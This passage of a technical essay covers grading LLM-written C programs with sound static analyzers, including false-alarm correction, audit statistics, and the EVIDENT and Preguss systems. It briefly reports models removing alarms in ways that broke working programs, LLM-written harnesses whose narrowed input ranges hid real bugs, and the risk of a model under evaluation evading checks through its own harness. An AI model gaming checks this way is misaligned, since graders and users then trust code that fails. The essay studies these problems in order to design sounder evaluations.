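The rule also protects against overconfidence. An engineer who is sure that an alarm is false may be wrong, as the people who wrote the Juliet tests were about the call to `abs`. Rewriting the code can take less time than proving that the alarm is false, and it leaves a clean report in which any new alarm stands out.

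Ebalard, Mouy and Benadjila (2019) show in *Journey to a RTE-free X.509 parser* that this can work for a whole program. They wrote C code to read X.509 certificates, which computers use to check each other's identity. Such code has to handle data from attackers, and a bug in it can compromise the security check.

When Ebalard and colleagues wrote their parser, no tool could verify the full C source code of most well-known projects. They therefore planned for Frama-C from the start and wrote the code in a way that made it easier to analyze. Their approach did not require the developer to be an expert in formal methods, and they proved that the parser had no runtime errors. Writing for the analyzer made this proof possible, and the parser still worked.

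### When checkable code deserves a better grade

Holzmann's rule suits software in which a failure could kill people or a security breach would be serious. In such software, a program that nobody can verify is worth less than one that Eva can prove safe, even if both are correct. Giving up recursion or dynamic memory to make that proof possible may be reasonable. A grader for such software can treat a false alarm as a real but minor fault, provided the model's instructions specify which analyzer and settings its code has to satisfy.

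Without that information, a model loses marks for choices it had no reason to avoid. If a task asks for an ordinary desktop program that stores any number of messages, a linked list is a normal solution. A fixed array would get a better report from the analyzer but serve the user worse, because it limits how many messages the program can store. When the aim is to compare how often models write correct code, a false alarm should not count against either solution.

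It also matters whether a change helps with more than one tool. An explicit loop bound makes code easier for human readers and almost any analyzer to check, so rewarding it encourages better code. Cilium's inline assembly helps only with one verifier, and the changes that avoid verifier bugs may become pointless with the next kernel version. Rewarding the assembly encourages learning a particular tool's weaknesses.

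A grader can reward checkable code without rewarding missing functionality by requiring every program to pass functional tests before a clean report earns any credit. The tests need to cover the limits of the task, such as an empty group or the largest number of messages. If speed matters, the task should also set a time limit, since otherwise splitting a program as BMC's developers did would not lower the grade.

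If a model revises its code in response to alarms, the grader should run the same tests on the first and final versions. In the BaxBench results, the share of flagged programs and the share of working programs fell together, a clear sign that the model was removing alarms in ways that stopped programs from working.

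## Separating real errors from false alarms and correcting the score

The share of programs with no alarms is only a lower bound on the share of error-free programs. A grader can estimate the true share by auditing a random sample of the programs with alarms. The programs without alarms need no audit as long as the analyzer is sound.

### Estimating the share of error-free programs

Suppose a model has written 200 programs, of which 96 are clean and 104 have alarms. The grader draws 40 of the 104 at random and settles every alarm in them. In 26 of the 40 programs, all the alarms are false. The other 14 contain a real error. If the same 65% holds for all 104, the estimated share of error-free programs is

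(96 + 104 × 26/40) / 200 = 163.6/200 ≈ 0.82

The clean share alone was 0.48. The estimate also implies that about 41% of the error-free programs (67.6 of 163.6) drew a false alarm.

Another random sample would have given a slightly different result. Let *N* be the number of programs, *M* the number with alarms, *k* the number audited and *p* the share of those that are error-free. The standard error of the estimate is

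(*M*/*N*) × √[ *p*(1 − *p*)/(*k* − 1) × (1 − *k*/*M*) ]

The factor 1 − *k*/*M* is the finite-population correction. It lowers the standard error because the audit has covered 40 of the 104 doubtful programs, and it reaches zero when the audit covers all of them. The standard error is 0.031, so the 95% interval runs from 0.76 to 0.88, a margin of about 6 points either way. Auditing 20 programs would give a margin of 10 points, and auditing 80 would give 3.

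The analyzer makes the audit much more efficient. Without it, a grader who audited 40 programs drawn from all 200 would have an interval of about 11 points either way.

These intervals describe the 200 programs at hand. If the grader wants to estimate how often the model writes error-free code for tasks of this kind, the choice of programs adds uncertainty, and the interval widens from 6 to about 8 points either way.

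The calculation fails if the auditor picks the programs that look easiest or leaves out the ones that are hard to decide. If 2 of the 14 programs had remained undecided, the grader could calculate the estimate twice, counting them first as faulty and then as error-free, and report a range of 0.82 to 0.84 before adding the sampling error.

### Why each model needs its own audit

In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published a way to correct the results of imperfect diagnostic tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLMs that grade answers. The correction requires the grader's *sensitivity*, the share of correct answers it accepts, and its *specificity*, the share of incorrect answers it rejects.

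true share = (score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

A sound analyzer rejects every faulty program, so its specificity is 1. Its sensitivity is 1 − *a*, where *a* is the program false-alarm rate. The formula then reduces to score / (1 − *a*), which is the earlier noise model solved for the share of error-free programs. In the example, 0.48/0.587 gives 0.82 again.

Unlike a sound analyzer, an LLM judge can be wrong in both directions. Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge that accepts 30% of incorrect answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. Its raw score is too high when the true share of correct answers is below 0.75 and too low when that share is above 0.75.

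Measuring *a* once and using it for every model can leave the ranking wrong. In the earlier example, models A and B scored 0.40 and 0.48, although A wrote more error-free programs. If the grader applies A's false-alarm rate of 50% to both, the corrected scores are 0.80 and 0.96, which doubles B's false lead. With B's own rate of 20%, its corrected score is 0.60, below A's 0.80.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this also happens with real data. The study used LLM judges to compare two models on multiple-choice questions. On the biology questions, using the same correction for both models produced a confident result in the wrong direction.

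Fiedler also shows that the error from sharing grows as the formula's denominator shrinks. For a sound analyzer, the denominator is 1 − *a*, so the correction is least reliable where false alarms are most common. If the false-alarm rate is 90% but the grader uses 88%, a score of 0.08 is corrected to 0.67 instead of 0.80.

Even a separate false-alarm rate for each model corrects the score less precisely than an audit of the programs with alarms. If the grader estimated the 41% from 50 other programs by the same model, all known to be error-free, the corrected score would be uncertain by about 22 points either way, according to the variance formula in Lee and colleagues. With the audit of 40 programs, the uncertainty is 8 points.

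Comparing two models also combines the uncertainty of two audits. If each estimate has an interval of plus or minus 6 points, the interval for their difference is about plus or minus 9, so we can't tell from a smaller gap which model did better on these programs.

### Reporting a range without an audit

A grader who cannot audit the alarms can still report a range, from the share of programs with no alarms to 1 minus the share with a confirmed error. If 22 of the 104 programs with alarms fail ordinary tests, the range is 0.48 to 0.89.

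Under the assumptions of the analysis, the true share for these 200 programs must lie within this range. It is not a confidence interval, because it involves no sampling. One model is certainly better than another on the tested programs if the lower end of its range is above the upper end of the other's. If the ranges overlap, either model could be better, and the grader can narrow the ranges by resolving more alarms. Each program resolved moves one end of a range by half a percentage point.

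### Settling a single alarm

Confirming an alarm takes only one failing input, but dismissing it requires showing that no permitted input causes the error, so no single method does both well.

| Method | If it succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun with more effort | The alarm is false under the harness | The alarm stays open |
| Search for a failing input | The error is real | The alarm stays open, unless the search tried every input |
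| Deductive proof of the assertion | The alarm is false under the stated preconditions | The alarm stays open |
| Expert review | The result is as good as the expert's argument | The alarm stays open |

Rerunning the analyzer takes the least effort because only the precision settings need to change. The grader can also search for a failing input by compiling the program with sanitizers and running it on many inputs, including the limits of each range. A failure counts only if the task permits the input that caused it.

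For small input ranges, the search can even prove that an alarm is false by trying every input. The function that divides an amount among a group has about 101 million possible pairs of arguments, which a computer can try in seconds. The function that averages 100 sensor readings has far too many possible inputs for this.

Expert review is slow. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), a study at the Chinese technology company Tencent, reports that inspecting an alarm manually takes 10 to 20 minutes. At that rate, 40 alarms take about 7 to 13 hours, and a single program can raise several. Experts are also sometimes wrong, so a reviewer who calls an alarm false should write down the argument for someone else to check.

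### EVIDENT: an LLM builds the harness and Eva decides

Android's audio code contains a bug that shows how an alarm can look false. Simplified, the code is:

```c
long count = input[0];      /* an attacker can choose any value */
if (count > 16) return -1;
int n = count;
for (int i = 1; i < n; i++)
    items[i] = input[i];    /* items has 16 elements */
```

The loop can write past the end of `items` even though the check seems to prevent it, because `count` is a 64-bit number and can be negative. The value −4,294,967,279 passes the check, and storing it in a 32-bit `int` keeps only the lower 32 bits, which equal 17. The loop then writes to `items[16]`, one element past the end. An LLM-based filter and human reviewers had both dismissed the warning about this code.

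EVIDENT, the system from Li and colleagues mentioned earlier, settles such warnings in five steps, without relying on an LLM's opinion:

1. Another analyzer supplies a warning, with the untrusted input, the place of the possible error and the path the value takes between them.
2. An LLM reads the surrounding kernel code and writes a harness. It chooses where to enter the driver and builds the objects the driver expects. It may not choose numbers. Each numeric input has to cover the full range of its C type.
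3. Three checks examine the harness. If one fails, the LLM receives the reason and can try to repair the harness.
4. Eva analyzes an accepted harness at precision level 1, then at level 11 with a limit of 15 minutes.
5. EVIDENT discards the warning only if Eva rules out the reported error. It keeps the warning if the error remains possible or if there is no usable result.

The first check compares each input's values just after the harness sets them with its values just before the driver code begins. In one case, the LLM let an index take any possible value but then added a test that returned early if the index was too large, which removed the values that could cause the error.

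The second check confirms that Eva reaches the operation named in the warning. One harness contained a structure with a missing field, so the analysis stopped at an invalid read before reaching that operation. The third check looks for gaps in the reported path. One harness left a callback function empty, and the driver took a fallback path that skipped part of the code in question.

The results for the 160 false alarms and 40 real bugs depended on the LLM that wrote the harness.

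| LLM that wrote the harness | False alarms discarded | False alarms kept after analysis | False alarms without a result | Bugs discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 102 | 57 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 49 | 13 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 94 | 45 | 21 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 78 | 38 | 44 | 0 |

When the analysis produced a result, all four models discarded between 64% and 68% of the false alarms. Weaker models fell short mainly by failing to build an acceptable harness, which left more warnings unresolved but hid no bugs.

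With GPT-5.5, 58 false alarms remained. Eva's limited precision contributed to 22 of them. In 21, the analysis used a simplified model of a function instead of its code, and in 9 the harness skipped a check that the real callers perform. A grader who has the complete source of a small program should encounter the last two problems less often.

The systems that left the final decision to GPT-5.5 discarded 123 to 127 of the false alarms but missed 11 to 18 bugs. Of these systems, OpenAI's coding agent Codex missed the fewest bugs when explicitly told to avoid dismissing real ones. All of them had higher accuracy than EVIDENT because false alarms outnumbered bugs four to one in the test. Accuracy is therefore a bad measure for choosing an alarm filter. In grading, each dismissed bug could let a faulty program pass.

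Relaxing the rules for the harness also hid bugs, even with Eva making the decision:

| Version, all with GPT-5.5 | False alarms discarded | Bugs discarded |
|---|---|---|
| LLM chooses input values, no checks | 116 | 9 |
| Full input ranges, no checks | 99 | 1 |
| Full ranges and checks, but the LLM decides | 98 | 4 |
| Complete EVIDENT | 102 | 0 |

In eight of the nine cases in the first row, the LLM chose a range that was too narrow. Those narrow ranges are also why this version discarded the most false alarms. In the third row, the LLM was given Eva's results and still dismissed four real bugs, three of them because it got C's integer rules wrong.

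The method missed none of 40 bugs, but a method that misses 7% of bugs would still have about a 5% chance of that result. All but one of the bugs also came from the same detector. The checks do not cover deliberate evasion, which is another reason not to let the model under evaluation write its own harness. An attempt with GPT-5.5 cost about $0.50 and took about ten minutes, mostly for Eva's analysis.

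Other studies let the LLM judge warnings and report better filtering. In the Tencent study, the best methods removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms while keeping most of the real bugs. *ZeroFalse* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2025) used LLMs to judge CodeQL warnings about Java programs. On code from real projects, the best model, GPT-5, recognized 91% of the true warnings and dismissed the rest. That may be acceptable for developers with too many warnings to read, but it would end the guarantee that a passing program has no runtime errors.

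### Preguss: proving that alarms are false

WP can settle alarms that Eva cannot, but experts need a long time to write the contracts and loop invariants it requires. *A Tale of 1001 LoC* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents Preguss, which has an LLM write them, guided by the possible errors that Eva or RTE reports.

In this example from the paper, Preguss starts from a possible division by zero:

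```c
int id(int x) { return x; }
void one(void)  { int x = id(1); 1 / x; }
void zero(void) { id(0); }
```

WP analyzes each function separately and relies only on the contract of `id` to reason about its result. If the LLM adds the postcondition that `id` returns its argument, WP can prove that `x` is 1 and the division is safe. But the LLM might instead respond to the division by adding a precondition that the argument of `id` must not be 0. The harmless call `id(0)` then violates the contract, which creates a new false alarm.

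Sometimes a precondition is the right answer. A function that computes an absolute value really does need one that excludes the smallest `int`, and a call that violates it is a real error. Preguss reduces the risk of wrong preconditions by working upward from the functions that call no others:

1. It takes one possible error, together with the function that contains it and the functions called there.
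2. The LLM writes preconditions and loop invariants for the containing function. If WP still cannot prove the operation safe, the LLM adds postconditions for the called functions, but no preconditions.
3. If the proof fails, the LLM sees what WP could not prove and revises its work, up to twice in the main experiments.
4. Preguss adds anything still unproved to a list of *hypotheses* and continues with the next possible error.

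At the end, the program is free of runtime errors if every hypothesis is true. A hypothesis may remain because the error is real, the solver reached its limits, a precondition is too strict, or the LLM could not find the right specification. A person still has to determine which.

On 51 small programs, Preguss completed the proof for 46 in at least one of three attempts, compared with 17 for an earlier system, AutoSpec. Preguss's average success rate was 80%. But Eva alone can prove all 51 free of runtime errors, so the team used RTE's assertions to give the LLM something to prove. For short programs, a grader should try Eva first.

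The larger programs are a better test of what Preguss adds. Preguss divides each program into checks, which include possible runtime errors and the preconditions at function calls.

| Program | Lines | Checks proved, average | Reduction in expert work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contiki encryption module | 544 | 95% | 89% |
| X.509 parser module | 1,199 | 87% | 84% |
| Spacecraft control system | 1,280 | 88% | 81% |
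| Atomthreads scheduler | 1,451 | 78% | Not measured |

The last column compares the number of specifications an expert had to add, correct or remove with the number in a complete manual proof. For Contiki, the expert made 8 to 15 changes, while a complete manual proof has 111 specifications. This comparison does not measure hours of work, and the specifications left to the expert may be the hardest. Atomthreads uses linked lists, and experts could not finish its proof within five working days.

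In the spacecraft software, the unproved hypotheses included six real errors, which the developers confirmed. In one case, a function read data from a sensor into an array, but if the amount of data was wrong, it returned 0 without filling the array. The calling function ignored the return value and used the array anyway. Preguss had proved that the array was initialized only if the function returned 1, which led the reviewers to the missing check.

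Specifications also have to state which memory a loop or function may change. Without this, WP treats a loop that only reads an array, for example, as if it might change the array's address, and cannot prove the read safe. *AutoFraming* (2026) found that, in real programs, Preguss produced adequate statements of this kind for only 33% of functions, compared with about 92% for a method designed to produce them.

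The preconditions of the entry function matter most for grading. No other function in the submission calls it, so WP never checks them at a call, and an overly strict precondition can go unnoticed. The grader can avoid this by including the harness in the program, so that WP has to prove each precondition for the inputs the harness allows.

### How LLMs weigh an analyzer's claims

An LLM that helps with an audit usually sees the analyzer's report, which can influence its judgment. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, measured this influence with pairs of C and C++ functions, each pair containing a vulnerable function and its fixed version. They gave notes from an analyzer built for the study to 11 model configurations. Some notes were true. Others were false assurances that a missing check was present, or false warnings that an existing check was missing.

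False assurances did more harm than false warnings. Compared with true notes about the same operations, they lowered the share of vulnerabilities that models detected by up to 19 percentage points. False warnings did not significantly lower any model's accuracy. The models often looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. One model, deepseek-chat, disputed 80% of the false warnings but only 28% of the false assurances.

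When Liu and Gao asked the model to check each claim against the code in a separate step, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false warnings. On new functions, showing it the refuted claims before the final judgment raised its accuracy when given false assurances from 54% to 66%. A second model improved by only 6 points, which could be due to chance.

In the separate step, the model also wrongly rejected 45% of the true warnings it checked. GPT-5.5 dismissed bugs in the EVIDENT tests too. These results are a strong reason not to pass code just because an LLM judges an alarm to be false.

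The study used single functions without their callers, and its false notes were deliberately invented. A sound analyzer rarely gives a false assurance, but a script can create one by summarizing an incomplete run as "no errors found". A grader who gives an LLM the analyzer's report should therefore include the coverage, the harness assumptions and any unproved annotations.

### A grading procedure with four outcomes

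A grader can combine these methods as follows:

1. Fix the harness, the analyzer's version and all options before looking at the submissions. Reject programs that do not compile and report their number separately.
2. Run the analyzer with the same series of settings and limits for every program.
3. Run every program with sanitizers on inputs the task permits. If a clean program fails, look for a mistake in the harness or a bug in the analyzer before calculating any score.
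4. Try to prove the remaining alarms false. Accept a proof only if it covers every input in the harness. An LLM may write the specifications, but the prover has to check them.
5. Assign each program one of the four outcomes below.
6. For each model, audit a random sample of the programs in the last two groups.

| Outcome | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | The analysis is complete and no alarms or unproved claims remain | 110 |
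| Confirmed error | A permitted input makes the program fail | 30 |
| Unresolved alarm | The analysis is complete, but an alarm is neither confirmed nor proved false | 45 |
| Not analyzed | No run was complete, and no test found an error | 15 |

In step 4, a program moves to the clean group only if proofs remove all its alarms. Functional tests remain a separate requirement.

For the 200 programs in the table, the range is 0.55 to 0.85. If the grader audits 30 of the 60 open programs and finds 20 error-free, the estimate is (110 + 60 × 20/30)/200 = 0.75, plus or minus about 4 percentage points. The audit is smaller than in the first example, but the interval is narrower because the tests had already settled 30 programs.

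The four counts belong next to the estimate. If a later version of the analyzer or a better prover settles more of the open programs under the same harness and definition of an error, the range can only narrow.
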